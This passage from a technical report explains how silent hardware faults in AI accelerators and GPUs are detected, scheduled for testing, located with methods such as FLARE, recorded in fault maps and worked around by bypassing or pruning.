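With its first settings, PEPR accounted for all but 47 of the 32,723 failures. All 47 were suspected short circuits, and four of them joined wires too far apart to fit in one box. After adjusting the settings, Li and colleagues reported a match for every failure.

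This result is less conclusive than it sounds because they adjusted the settings on the same failures they used to judge the method. PEPR also allows a region to go wrong in any way, so it matches a failure more easily than a model that predicts one particular behaviour. Nigh and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they had to reconstruct exactly how the defective region behaved. They first used only the circuit inside each box and succeeded for 43.3 per cent of their 989 failures. Adding one or two levels of neighbouring logic gates raised this to 94.6 per cent with smaller boxes and 97.7 per cent with the largest ones. Neither study applied PEPR patterns to chips that had passed other tests, so neither shows whether PEPR catches defects that those tests miss. *Region-based Characterization of Defective Logic Circuits* (2025) uses the same regions to diagnose failed chips.

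PEPR's main drawback is the number of patterns it needs, which Mitra and colleagues expect to be 10 to 100 times as many as for ordinary tests. The CASP test in the third section takes 1.2 seconds and 52 megabytes for one processor core. With that many more patterns, it would take between 12 seconds and two minutes, and between 0.5 and 5 gigabytes before compression. That is a lot for factory testing but may be acceptable in the field.

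In the first trial, PEPR needed 523,863 patterns for one core of the test chip, about 3,000 times the 176 needed for stuck-at faults. Because memory was limited, the software had to split the work into 183 runs, which produced many redundant patterns. Li and colleagues estimate that avoiding this could reduce the total to about 192,000, still about 1,100 times the stuck-at number.

PEPR's own coverage figure also depends on which faults are counted. The patterns detected only 59.8 per cent of the 37.1 billion faults that the method listed, but 29 to 43 per cent of the faults, depending on the wiring layers, could not be exposed by any input. When Li and colleagues excluded such faults, coverage was 92 to 95 per cent.

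The method does not yet cover defects that depend on timing or input order, so it could miss the early stages of wear-out.

### The chance that a test sees an error

Even a test that uses the defective circuit may see no error if the defect is intermittent. Google's median for defective accelerators, 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked training, is 0.000916 per hour. If errors occur independently at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing at least one in *t* hours is

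1 − e^(−*rt*)

A one-hour test that provoked errors no more often than ordinary training would have about a 0.09 per cent chance of detecting a faulty chip with the median error rate. A day of testing would raise that chance to only 2.2 per cent.

A harsher test is meant to make errors more frequent, for example by lowering the voltage or by using data that exercise the weak circuit more often. The table shows the effect of different increases in the error rate.

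| Error rate compared with training | Chance of an error in one hour | Time needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.09% | 136 days |
| 100 times | 8.8% | 33 hours |
| 1,000 times | 60% | 3.3 hours |
| 10,000 times | 99.99% | 20 minutes |

These figures describe one chip with the median error rate. Half of the known defective accelerators had higher error rates, and some of them may have been much easier to catch. But chips that make errors often are more likely to be discovered, so the undiscovered ones may be harder to catch than the chip in the table.

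A demanding program does not necessarily raise the error rate much. Google also ran many system-level tests on general-purpose processors it knew were defective, and the median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours. That is close to the rate for accelerators in ordinary training, though these are different types of chip.

The multiplication also works only if the test can trigger the defect. If a test never applies the pair of inputs needed to expose a slow path, the error rate from that path is zero, no matter how long the test runs or at what voltage.

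## When to test and what it costs in throughput

A fault can spoil results from the moment it appears until a test or check catches it. Frequent testing shortens this period but takes time away from real work. The best schedule depends on how long a test takes, how often faults appear and how likely a test is to catch a fault.

### Occasions for testing

| Occasion | What has to wait | Main advantage | What it can miss |
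|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The device's first task | The test can overwrite everything | Faults that appear later or only when the chip is warm |
| Between tiles | The array, for a few cycles | The test covers the weights about to be used | Faults outside the array |
| Between jobs | The next job | The test can last for minutes or hours | Faults that appear during a long job |
| Idle cycles | Nothing, if the test ends in time | Frequent tests under working conditions | Faults that only a long test exposes |
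| On spare machines | Nothing | The test can last for hours | Faults in machines that are in use |
| When drained for repair | One machine | The test can use unusual voltages and clock speeds | Faults that appear between repairs |
| After a suspicious event | The affected job | The test can repeat the work that went wrong | Errors that look normal |

Start-up suits destructive tests because the chip holds no data that needs saving. But a restart can hide a fault. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU at ByteDance in which a diagnostic tool had found a memory fault. The GPU passed every offline test immediately after a reboot, but a month later it corrupted data again and the tool reported the same fault. This is only one case, but it is a reason to test a suspect machine before restarting it.

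Idle time also occurs inside a job. Many training systems split a model into stages on different GPUs, and a GPU is idle while it waits for data from another stage. Engineers call these gaps pipeline bubbles. AEGIS, Lei and colleagues' system, records suspicious results as they occur and uses the gaps to verify them, in some cases by repeating the calculation. *SCOUT* (2026), another system for large training jobs, repeats selected work between training steps, and the operator can set a separate interval for each kind of check.

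Strauch proposes hardware that keeps the state of several programs at once and switches between them every few clock cycles, so a test can run alongside normal work without interrupting it or waiting for a gap. The test still uses time slots that another program could have had. Software could test critical control logic more often than, say, the floating-point unit.

Large training systems keep spare machines ready to replace failed ones. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, mentions scanning both idle machines and spares for silent data corruption. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes spares that check themselves before they join a job.

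Testing after a suspicious event, such as a sudden jump in the training loss, concentrates effort where a fault is more likely. But 15 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS found had caused no visible training failure, so an operator who waited for one would have missed them.

### Costs besides time

Scan and memory tests destroy the chip's state. Semiconductor Engineering's *Automotive Functional Safety Using LBIST and Other Detection Methods* says that a safety-critical chip using logic self-test must have its state restored. A training job saves its state by writing a checkpoint, a stored copy of the model from which training can resume.

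Testing an otherwise idle chip still uses power, and the resulting heat may force the chip to lower its clock speed when normal work resumes. Frequent tests at high temperature or voltage also add to wear-out.

Stored patterns take up space, about 640 megabytes for the largest set of NVDLA tests. The chip has to fetch them over connections that the application may also be using.

A test can disturb the supply voltage of neighbouring circuits and compete with them for memory. In most large training jobs, the chips exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest one, so a test that slows one chip slows the whole job.

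Measurement can hide a fault. When Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026) added software to record intermediate results on defective GPUs at ByteDance, the error rates of two GPUs fell, probably because the recording changed the timing of the work.

### How often to test

Suppose a job stops every *T* hours for a test of *c* hours. If *c* is much shorter than *T*, testing takes up *c*/*T* of the time.

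Faults appear at a rate of *r* per hour across the whole job, and each test catches an existing fault with probability *p*. A fault appears on average halfway between two tests, so the next test comes *T*/2 hours later. Catching the fault takes 1/*p* tests on average, and each test after the first adds another *T* hours. The average delay is therefore

*T*/2 + (1/*p* − 1)*T* = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

If all the work done during this delay is lost, the total share of time lost to testing and faults is

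*c*/*T* + *rT*(1/*p* − 1/2)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*T* = √(*c* / (*r*(1/*p* − 1/2)))

For example, a training job may use 10,000 chips, and Google estimates that about ten of them will silently corrupt data during their lifetime. If the chips last five years and these faults appear evenly over that time, *r* is about 0.00023 per hour, or one fault every six months. The table shows the best interval for a one-minute test.

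| Chance that one test catches the fault (*p*) | Best interval | Average work lost per fault | Total throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | 6 hours | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 7 hours | 10 hours | 0.48% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 hours | 26 hours | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 51 minutes | 85 hours | 3.9% |

The interval can be approximate, because doubling or halving it raises the total loss by only a quarter. But testing only between jobs can be far too infrequent. If the same job ran for 30 days between tests, faults would reduce its throughput by about 8 per cent even with a perfect test.

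The one-minute test stops all 10,000 chips at the same time, because if they took turns, the others would have to wait 10,000 times. Chips that work independently, such as those answering separate users' requests, can take turns without making the others wait, and a fault in one chip spoils only that chip's work. The fault rate to use is then that of a single chip, which is 10,000 times lower, so the best interval is 100 times longer, or about 50 days for a perfect test. An operator should test more often if a wrong answer does more harm than wasting the time spent computing it.

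The real fault rate may be higher than in the example. AEGIS identified 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, which corresponds to 0.0037 per hour for 10,000 GPUs, or 16 times the assumed rate. At that rate, the best interval would be a quarter as long, about three hours for a perfect test. But 13 of the 18 incidents came in the first half of the deployment, and some of the GPUs may have been defective from the start, so new faults probably appear at a lower rate in a cluster that has already been tested.

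The formula also assumes that every fault is eventually caught. If a test can never trigger a certain defect, *p* is zero for that defect, and testing more often will not help. When *p* varies between faults, the calculation should use the average of 1/*p*, which gives hard-to-catch defects a disproportionate effect on the interval. If half of the faults have *p* = 1 and half have *p* = 0.1, the average of 1/*p* is 5.5 and the interval is 3.8 hours. Using the average *p* of 0.55 instead would give 7.4 hours, which is too long.

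Real defects vary much more than this. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the work that had exposed each defective GPU, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million repeats. They conclude that passing a fixed-length stress test is not a reliable criterion for accepting a GPU.

Assuming that all work after a fault is lost is probably too pessimistic. Tyagi and colleagues found that training tolerates rare errors, and an intermittent fault may cause no error for days. But the formula leaves out the time needed to find the faulty chip and restart the job, and it assumes that the operator still has a checkpoint from before the fault.

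A longer test may also be more likely to catch the fault. Suppose each minute of testing has an independent 10 per cent chance of catching it. A ten-minute test then has a 65 per cent chance, and the best interval between tests is 26 hours. The total loss is 1.3 per cent, almost the same as for the one-minute test. But if saving and restoring the job's state adds a minute to every test, the loss rises to 1.7 per cent with one-minute tests and stays at 1.3 per cent with ten-minute ones. Fewer, longer tests are therefore better when saving and restoring the state is slow.

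If tests run only in idle time, *c* is close to zero, and the operator can test as often as idle time, power and heat allow.

### Time limits in vehicles

A car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there cannot undo the braking by returning to a checkpoint. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, therefore uses a fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the hazardous event it could cause. According to SemiWiki, the system must detect the fault and reach a safe state within this interval. The interval depends on the hazard, so no single figure applies to every accelerator.

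Suppose the interval is 100 milliseconds for some function of a car, and reaching a safe state takes 30. The car then has 70 milliseconds to detect the fault. A fault that appears just after a test has checked the affected circuit can't be detected until the next test. A complete NVDLA self-test takes up to 17.28 milliseconds. If one started every 50 milliseconds, the delay would be at most about 67 milliseconds, which is within the limit, but testing would take up 35 per cent of the accelerator's time. For the smallest network in that study, the test takes 1.57 milliseconds, so it would take up only 3 per cent.

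A start-up test cannot meet such a limit for a fault that appears during the drive, because the next start may be hours away. It also has to be short, because drivers will not tolerate a long wait before the car starts, as Electronic Design's *Nondestructive memory BIST for runtime automotive test* (2018) notes. A test run after the driver switches the car off can take as long as necessary.

Tests at start-up and shutdown are better suited to what ISO 26262 calls latent faults, which are different from the latent manufacturing defects described earlier. A latent fault is harmless by itself but goes unnoticed until another fault occurs. For example, a broken comparison circuit does no harm while the accelerator works correctly, but it would not raise an alarm if the accelerator later malfunctioned. The standard allows more time to detect such faults, so one test per drive may be enough. Semiconductor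 Engineering's *Challenges Of Logic BiST In Automotive ICs* describes logic self-test as a recommended way to find them.

During the drive, a controller can divide a long self-test into slices. Tech Design Forum's *How to use runtime monitoring for automotive functional safety* gives the example of an image processor that runs one slice between camera frames. The controller tracks which slice comes next and checks an intermediate signature after each one. If the test has 12 slices and the camera takes 30 frames per second, a complete test takes 400 milliseconds, well over the 70-millisecond limit above. According to the article, slicing sometimes cannot provide the required coverage in time. A system with a tight limit may therefore need to check its real results continuously, for instance with checksums or duplicate hardware.

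Traditional logic self-test also often misses the 90 per cent coverage target for level D, the standard's strictest safety level, according to Siemens, which sells a faster alternative. NVIDIA gives a similar target for the less strict level B. Both figures could be right, because the standard has separate targets for latent faults and for faults that are dangerous on their own.

According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Automotive Test Moves In-System*, some tests must run while the vehicle is in operation, but no standard specifies exactly which tests run when. The manufacturer has to include its own plan in the certification.

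### What testing finds in data centres

Google's record for one widely used server platform shows how much each stage of testing contributes. The last column, calculated from the published counts, compares the number of defective machines each method found with the number that earlier methods had missed.

| Method | Machines found per million | Share of all machines found | Share of those still to be found |
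|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 479 | 12% | 12% |
| Online and offline tests | 1,099 | 29% | 33% |
| System health signals | 1,886 | 49% | 83% |
| Checks in users' software | 393 | 10% | 100% |

The tests before deployment lasted a few days and could not have found defects that developed later, so their low share does not necessarily mean they were poor tests. The figure for users' checks is 100 per cent by definition, because the table omits defective machines that nobody has found.

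System health signals include crashes, hangs and error reports. Under one of its rules, Google treats a processor core as suspect when crashes of the operating system are concentrated on it, for example when at least 80 per cent of the machine's crashes in 30 days happened there. The rule also requires at least five crashes, in at least three different functions, because a software bug would tend to crash the same function repeatedly. Mitra and colleagues report that further testing found silent data corruption in more than 70 per cent of such cases. Fewer than 10 per cent were false alarms, and the rest were unclear. The rule is for general-purpose processors, and a GPU or systolic array may need a different one.

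Meta (2025) uses two testing programs. Fleetscanner runs during maintenance, such as firmware upgrades and repairs, and covers all of Meta's machines every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs alongside normal workloads for milliseconds to seconds at a time and covers all the machines within days.

The formula above gives an average wait of 23 to 30 days before Fleetscanner detects a fault that its tests are certain to catch. If each test has a 10 per cent chance of catching the fault, the average wait is 14 to 19 months. Ripple's tests are shorter and may be less likely to catch a given fault, but they run much more often. If Ripple tested a machine every three days with the same 10 per cent chance, the average wait would be about a month.

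A third Meta system, Hardware Sentinel, runs no tests. It looks for unusual patterns in the exceptions that applications raise, and Meta says it outperforms testing-based methods by 41 per cent. This agrees with Google's experience that signals from normal operation reveal many defects that tests miss. Meta uses these methods on AI and other hardware but does not give separate results for accelerators.

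Tesla used a background test on Dojo, its AI supercomputer, whose wafer-sized processors have up to 8,850 cores each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla details how it finds punishing defective cores*, each core receives half a megabyte of random instructions. The cores pass these instructions to one another and run them in turn, which avoids slow communication with the host computer. They run each set several times without resetting their internal state, so the conditions vary between runs.

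Most defects showed up after a core had run 1 to 100 gigabytes of instructions, which took seconds to minutes. Defects that were harder to detect needed more than 1,000 gigabytes, or several hours. A one-minute test would therefore have found many defects but missed the hardest ones. Regularly mixing register contents into a stored checksum made detection ten times as likely on cores that Tesla already knew were defective.

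An operator can also test some machines more often than others. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that estimates each machine's risk of an incident, then chooses when to test it and which programs to run. In a simulation, this reduced testing time by 92 per cent compared with running the full set, and the average time between incidents was slightly longer. The system found defects in 10.4 per cent of the machines it tested in Microsoft's Azure cloud. These were mostly slowdowns and failures, so the figure is not comparable with Google's count of chips that compute wrong results.

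Xiong and colleagues also found that the average time to a machine's next incident fell from 719 hours after the first incident to 152 hours after the twentieth. If the rate of new faults rose in the same proportion, the best test interval would be about half as long. Part of the fall may be a selection effect, since only the most failure-prone machines have 20 incidents.

For the Gemini 2.5 models, Google's training system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the system repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps and that 6 per cent of these repeats revealed hardware corruption, or roughly one corrupted step in 6,700. Most alarms were false, but each took little time because the system repeated only one step. The system identified faulty chips within minutes, whereas doing so could take many hours in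 earlier large runs. An error that leaves the measurements looking normal would not trigger a repeat.

AEGIS checks results even when nothing looks wrong. In Lei and colleagues' tests, checking every covered operation slowed training by up to 2.6 per cent. In production, ByteDance checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications and attention layers, which kept the slowdown to 0.86 per cent.

Lei and colleagues also ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines known to corrupt data. The tests took hours and identified only two, although ByteDance had earlier reported a detection rate of about 70 per cent. All eight machines had passed offline stress tests before joining the training cluster, so the defects that were easier to detect had already been screened out. A detection rate measured on new machines can therefore be much too high for later tests of the same machines.

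ByteDance's other system, SDCHunter, starts after a suspicious event. It repeats fewer than 100 training steps to isolate the group of machines at fault, and training resumes on the others within an hour. Its overhead is below 4 per cent. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected all of the confirmed defective GPUs, compared with 30 per cent for standard hardware tools. The comparison favours SDCHunter because the defective GPUs were ones it had already identified. It detected 91 per cent of simulated faults.

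Zheng and colleagues also recorded when ByteDance discovered each defect. Tests before deployment found 25 per cent. Engineers found another 25 per cent within two months, 10 per cent within six months, and 40 per cent after around a year. Zheng and colleagues blame gradual degradation, and the vendor's analysis points to changes in electrical resistance inside the computing circuits. This is some of the most direct evidence that GPUs wear out during AI training, but it comes from a small number of GPUs. The dates are also when engineers noticed the errors, which may have been long after the defects appeared.

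## Locating a fault and recording it in a fault map

A test can show that an array is faulty without showing which part to stop using. A device with only one accelerator has to keep using the working parts, so it must locate the fault, check that it is permanent, and record it in a fault map, a stored list of the parts known to be faulty.

### Why a column sum hides the row

Software can normally read only the result at the bottom of each column. Suppose a column has four rows with the weights 2, −9, 8 and 6. RunSAFER's first test pattern feeds a 1 into every row, so a fault-free column outputs 7. If the bit worth 4 is stuck at 1 in the first weight register, the 2 becomes a 6. If the same bit is stuck in the third register, the 8 becomes a 12. The column outputs 11 in both cases, so the test detects the fault but doesn't show which of the two rows it is in.

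The pattern of failing columns gives some information about the type of fault. Vacca and colleagues derive rules for interpreting this pattern from the way errors spread through a weight-stationary array.

| Columns that fail | Probable location |
|---|---|
| One | A weight or a partial sum in that column |
| Several neighbouring columns | The input register in the leftmost of them |
| Columns that are not neighbours | More than one fault |

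Comparing the results of the two complementary tests then distinguishes a wrong weight from a stuck sum, as described earlier. The rules have exceptions. An input fault in the last column affects only that column, so it looks like a weight or sum fault. If the faulty row has a weight of zero in some column, that column gives the right answer, and the gap makes one fault look like two. In the sparse arrays of Peltekis and colleagues, however, regular gaps of four columns in the fourth test normally indicate a single input fault.

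RunSAFER stores one pass-or-fail bit per column, which discards the sizes of the errors. For input faults, the sizes could in principle identify the row, because a wrong input shifts each column's output by the input error times the row's weight in that column. If three neighbouring columns are wrong by 6, −2 and 10, and only row five has weights in the ratio 3 : −1 : 5 in those columns, the fault is in row five.

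### How FLARE identifies the row

FLARE finds the row of a faulty weight register by giving each row a different test input. If a weight is wrong by *e* and its row receives the input *x*, the column's output shifts by *e* × *x*. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues choose inputs that have no common factors, such as 3, 5, 7 and 11 in a four-row example. A fault-free column outputs 83. If the third weight is 12 instead of 8, the output is 111, a shift of 28. Of the four inputs, only 7 divides 28, so the fault is in the third row and the error is 28 / 7 = 4.

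Another row's input divides the shift only if it divides the error itself. An error of 15 is ambiguous because both 3 and 5 divide it.

| Error in row three | Shift | Row 1 (÷ 3) | Row 2 (÷ 5) | Row 3 (÷ 7) | Row 4 (÷ 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | – | – | **4** | – |
| 15 | 105 | 35 | 21 | **15** | – |

A second pass identifies the faulty row. If every row receives a 1, the shift equals the error, 15, and the ratio 105 / 15 = 7 corresponds to the third row. FLARE's second pass uses the same primes in a different order, but any two sets of inputs will work if their ratio is different in every row.

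A single stuck bit changes a weight by a power of two, which no odd number above 1 can divide. With odd test inputs, one pass is therefore always enough to locate such a fault. FLARE also rejects any row that would require an impossibly large error. Its limit of 127 for 8-bit weights is slightly too low, because a stuck sign bit changes the weight by 128 and the check would reject the correct row.

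The number format limits how many rows one pass can cover. Signed 8-bit inputs go up to 127, a range with only 31 primes, while signed 16-bit inputs go up to 32,767, a range with 3,512. For a 256-row array, FLARE uses the 256 largest 16-bit primes. The only possible error size each of these divides is itself, so at most 255 of the 32,767 error sizes are ambiguous for any row.

| Format | Rows | Largest chance that one pass is ambiguous |
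|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8 | 5.5% |
| 8-bit | 16 | 11.8% |
| 8-bit | 31 | 53% |
| 16-bit | 256 | 0.8% |

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report a localisation probability above 0.98 for 16-bit arrays of up to 256 by 256. They simulated 500 random faults for each array size, and the results agreed with the calculation. The simulation and the calculation both assume that every error size is equally likely, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often real defects are ambiguous. For 8-bit arrays with more than 31 rows, they recommend two passes. About 9,800 different ratios are available, far more than are needed for 256 rows.

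Each pass adds one cycle, whatever the size of the array. For a 256 by 256 array, the paper reports an overhead of 0.01 per cent for one pass and 0.03 per cent for two, based on a simulated tile that takes 7,836 cycles, including loading the weights. If the weights load in the background and the tile processes only 256 input vectors, the overhead rises to 0.4 per cent for one pass and 0.8 per cent for two. These figures exclude the division checks, which the controller can do while the array works on the next tile. The overhead hardly matters if the device runs FLARE only after another test has failed.

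### When FLARE gives the wrong answer

FLARE covers only weight registers and assumes at most one faulty register per column. It can also find a fault only if the loaded weight activates it. Loading all zeros and then all ones would activate every stuck bit, but the array would have to reload the application's weights afterward.

Two faults in one column can look like a single fault in a working row. In the example, errors of 4 in the first row and −1 in the second shift the output by 12 − 5 = 7, as would an error of 1 in the third row alone. A second pass with all ones gives a shift of 3, and the ratio 7/3 matches no row. The second pass is therefore a useful check even when the first seems conclusive.

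A stuck bit in a partial sum shifts the output by a power of two, so no row matches and FLARE doesn't flag the wrong one. But a faulty multiplier can cause many different shifts, some of which will look like a wrong weight in another row. This is a serious gap because, as noted earlier, the multiplier is more likely to contain a defect than the adder.

Added hardware can also find the row. *Monitor Placement for Fault Localization in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Liu, 2023) describes monitors placed along the right and bottom edges of the array. Each monitor checks a signature of the partial sums. The first failing monitor on the right edge gives the row, and the first on the bottom edge gives the column. An *N* by *N* array needs 2*N* − 1 monitors. A 256 by 256 array therefore needs 511, which add 0.33 per cent to its area.

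Liu proves that this number is necessary and sufficient, assuming that an error spreads both right and down. In a weight-stationary array, however, a wrong weight affects only the sums below it. The monitors on the right edge would not detect the error unless the weight was in the last column, so they would not reveal its row.

### What a fault map should record

A list of locations is enough to avoid the faulty parts, but not to decide whether an entry is still correct or how much the fault matters. A useful entry would include at least the following.

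| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Row 3, column 41 | Shows which part to avoid |
| Fault type | Weight bit worth 4 stuck at 1 | Shows which computations it can affect |
| Size of error | 4 | Helps to judge the harm |
| Test conditions | 600 mV, 85 °C, clock speed, test version | Allows an exact retest |
| Confidence | Failed 3 of 3 retests | Separates suspected from confirmed faults |
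| Date | First failure and latest retest | Shows whether the chip is getting worse |

The test needs to locate a fault at least as precisely as the smallest unit that the hardware can disable. If the hardware can disable only whole columns, finding the column is enough for that purpose. With ten faults in different columns, a 256 by 256 array loses 0.015 per cent of its 65,536 elements if the hardware disables single elements, and 3.9 per cent if it disables whole columns. But Sadi and Guin (2020), in *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators*, point out that the elements of a systolic array work in lock-step, which makes it harder to switch off a single element than in designs with independent elements.

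If the fault is located less precisely than this, the device also loses working elements. Liu uses the term "isolation area" for a set of elements that the monitors cannot distinguish. One arrangement of three monitors in a 4 by 4 array has an isolation area of up to seven elements, so the device could lose seven elements to a single fault.

A more precise location can still help to confirm a fault, because two failures in the same element are better evidence than two failures somewhere in the same column. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* (2019) describes a fault map that applies this principle to memory in GPUs older than the Ampere generation (2020). The smallest unit the software can retire is a 64-kilobyte page, but the map stores exact addresses. An error-correcting code repairs single-bit errors and detects double-bit ones. The software retires a page after one double-bit error or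 two single-bit errors at the same address, but not after two single-bit errors at different addresses in the page.

The map also records the cause of each retirement and, in later software versions, the time. A faulty page stays in use until the applications stop and the GPU restarts, so the software shows whether any retirements are pending. A GPU can retire up to 64 pages, or about four megabytes. Its owner can return it after 60 retirements, or after 15 if at least one more page fails every week. The retirement times therefore help to distinguish a chip with a few old faults from one that is deteriorating.

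### Protecting the map

If the map is lost, a faulty chip looks sound. NVIDIA stores its map in non-volatile memory on the GPU, which keeps its contents without power, but entries can still go missing. According to the 2019 document, the GPU may fail to record a page if a job ends while the software is still writing the entry. This happens most often during a shutdown after a double-bit error, when the entry matters most. The memory also holds only a few hundred error addresses, and the software drops any beyond that.

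Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* warns that if the infoROM is corrupted, the GPU may keep using pages it should have retired. A safer design would keep two copies of the map, each with a checksum, and would retest the chip if the map was unreadable. In newer GPUs, the hardware replaces a failing row of memory with a spare one. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* says that these replacements last for the life of the GPU, so a wrong entry wastes a spare, which matters if spares are scarce. Ampere and later GPUs can replace up to 512 rows. When a memory bank runs out of spares, the GPU can reassign a spare from a row with a correctable error to one with an uncorrectable error.

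### Confirming that a fault is permanent

A single failed test may be due to a transient fault. The device should therefore reload the weights, which corrects any flipped bit, and repeat the test under the same conditions before it disables anything.

How confidently a retest can identify a permanent fault depends on how likely such a fault was before the retest. *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults* (Pizza, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) uses Bayes' rule to update that probability after each new result. It cites published measurements in which transient faults were 4 to 1,000 times as frequent as permanent ones.

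For example, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance after the first failure that the fault is permanent, and that a part without a permanent fault fails one retest in 1,000. The table shows the updated probability for a fault that causes most retests to fail and for an intermittent fault that causes few to fail.

| Retest results | If a permanent fault fails 90% of retests | If it fails 10% of retests |
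|---|---|---|
| One failure | 90% | 50% |
| Two failures | 99.99% | 99% |
| One pass | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Ten passes | Practically 0% | 0.4% |

Two failures are strong evidence of a fault, whether permanent or intermittent, provided that they are independent. They are not independent if a mistake in the test program makes a sound part fail every time. Passes are much weaker evidence that a part is sound if the suspected fault is intermittent, since ten passes only reduce the probability of a fault from 1 to 0.4 per cent.

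Pizza and colleagues show that a part usually still has some probability of a permanent fault even after passing an unlimited number of tests. It may have failed since the last few tests, or the tests may be unable to detect its fault.

They also separate the probability of a fault from the decision about what to do. Let *R* be the cost of removing a sound part and *K* the cost of keeping a faulty one. Removing the part is then the better choice if the probability of a permanent fault is above

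*R* / (*R* + *K*)

If keeping a faulty part does 99 times as much harm as removing a sound one, removal is justified once the probability of a fault exceeds 1 per cent. Disabling one column loses little capacity, so weak evidence may be enough. Removing a whole chip loses more, particularly on a spacecraft, where false alarms can use up the spares. Pizza and colleagues report that airlines and telephone companies often replaced modules in which the repair shop then found no permanent fault.

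### When nobody can reproduce the fault

A part can be faulty even if a repair shop finds no fault in it. Vendors could not reproduce any misbehaviour in 36 per cent of the chips Google returned, but some of those chips were probably sound. When a system with several chips fails, Google may return all of them because it cannot tell which one is at fault.

But Mitra and colleagues also give reasons why a defective chip could pass. For technical and legal reasons, vendors often cannot run the full program that failed, so they repeat their factory tests over a wider range of conditions. The error may depend on the order in which parts of a program run, on hidden internal state, or on voltage and temperature. Even a test that can trigger the error may have to run for days to do so.

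The 36 per cent is therefore neither a rate of false accusations nor a rate of missed defects. Suppose a returned chip has an 80 per cent chance of being defective, and the vendor's tests expose 60 per cent of defective chips. A chip that passes still has a 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.20), or 62 per cent, chance of being defective. Putting it back into service because it passed would probably be a mistake.

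Passing a test should clear a suspect part only if the test was likely to reproduce the original failure. This means running the same program on the same data at the same voltage, clock speed and temperature, for long enough to expect an error. If that is impossible, the entry should stay in the map as unconfirmed. The ByteDance GPU in the previous section failed again a month after passing its tests. In a case like this, if the first failure is on record, the second would be enough to justify removing the chip.

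## Reconfiguring an accelerator around known faults

Once a fault map shows where a permanent fault is, the owner can often keep using the accelerator without the faulty part. That part may be a single processing element, a column, a row of memory, a processor core or a whole machine. Avoiding a smaller part wastes less working hardware, but it takes a more precise map and usually extra circuits in the chip.

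### Bypassing one element

A bypass lets the partial sum from above skip a faulty element's multiplier and adder and go straight to the element below. The map must give the faulty element's row and column. The rest of the column still works, but the column's result lacks one product. In the two-by-two array from the first section, bypassing the top-right element removes the weight 2, so for the inputs (5, 6) the second column outputs 24 instead of 34.

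Loading a zero weight into the faulty element is not a substitute for bypassing it. In the example, the stuck bit is in the sum that the element sends down, so an element with a zero weight would still send down 4, and the column would deliver 28. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a bypass adds about 9 per cent to the area.

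In STRAIT ("Self-Test and Self-Recovery for AI Accelerator"), one of the scan methods described earlier, a multiplexer bypasses the adder during a test. For recovery, the multiplexer can stay in that position at each faulty element. The sum still passes through a register, so this would not help if the register were faulty.

An array may still be able to use the product from an element that is only slow. *STRIVE*, by Gundi, Mowri and colleagues, describes an array in which each column has a register with one bit per element, and setting the bit makes the element skip its calculation. In a second version, the slow element instead borrows time from the one below. The lower element has to finish its own multiplication before it needs the sum from above, and adding takes less than half a clock cycle, so an extra latch can capture the slow result half a cycle late and still deliver it in time.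 This doesn't help with a stuck bit or a result that is more than half a cycle late.

### Pruning and retraining

Bypassing an element has the same effect as pruning (setting to zero) every weight that the software assigns to it. Zhang and colleagues studied bypassing in 2018, after first simulating the effect of ignoring the faults. Four faulty elements in a 256 by 256 array, or 0.006 per cent of the total, reduced the accuracy of a speech-recognition network from 74.13 to 39.69 per cent. The errors were very large because the stuck bits often affected the high-order bits of the sums.

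Fault-aware pruning bypasses an accelerator's faulty elements. A second version also retrains the remaining weights while keeping the pruned ones at zero.

| Network | Pruning alone | Pruning and retraining, half the elements faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Negligible loss up to 25% faulty | Close to normal accuracy |
| Speech (TIMIT) | Negligible loss up to 25% faulty | 0.1% lower accuracy |
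| Photographs (AlexNet) | Marked loss as faults increase | 8% lower accuracy |

The first two networks were small and fully connected. AlexNet did worse partly because the software mapped all the convolution weights between one input channel and one output channel to a single element, so each faulty element removed 25 weights in the second layer. Retraining AlexNet took about an hour per chip, or 12 minutes with a slight loss of accuracy.

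The faults in these simulations were manufacturing defects in the arithmetic circuits, at random positions that a factory test had already located. Zhang and colleagues left ageing for later work. A chip that wears out needs a new model every time its fault map changes.

Later work extended the method to larger image networks, which can take hours to retrain. *eFAT* (Hanif and Shafique, 2023) reports that one pass of retraining on a single consumer GPU took 14 seconds for the VGG11 network on small images and about 150 minutes for the larger VGG16 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. One such pass of VGG16 for each of 1,000 damaged chips would take that GPU about 104 days.

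Hanif and Shafique reduce the retraining work by merging the fault maps of several chips and training one model that avoids all the faults. But if two chips each have 5 per cent of their elements faulty, in unrelated places, 9.75 per cent of the elements in the merged map are faulty, and the retraining needed rises faster than the fault rate. Merging is therefore worthwhile only if the maps overlap considerably.

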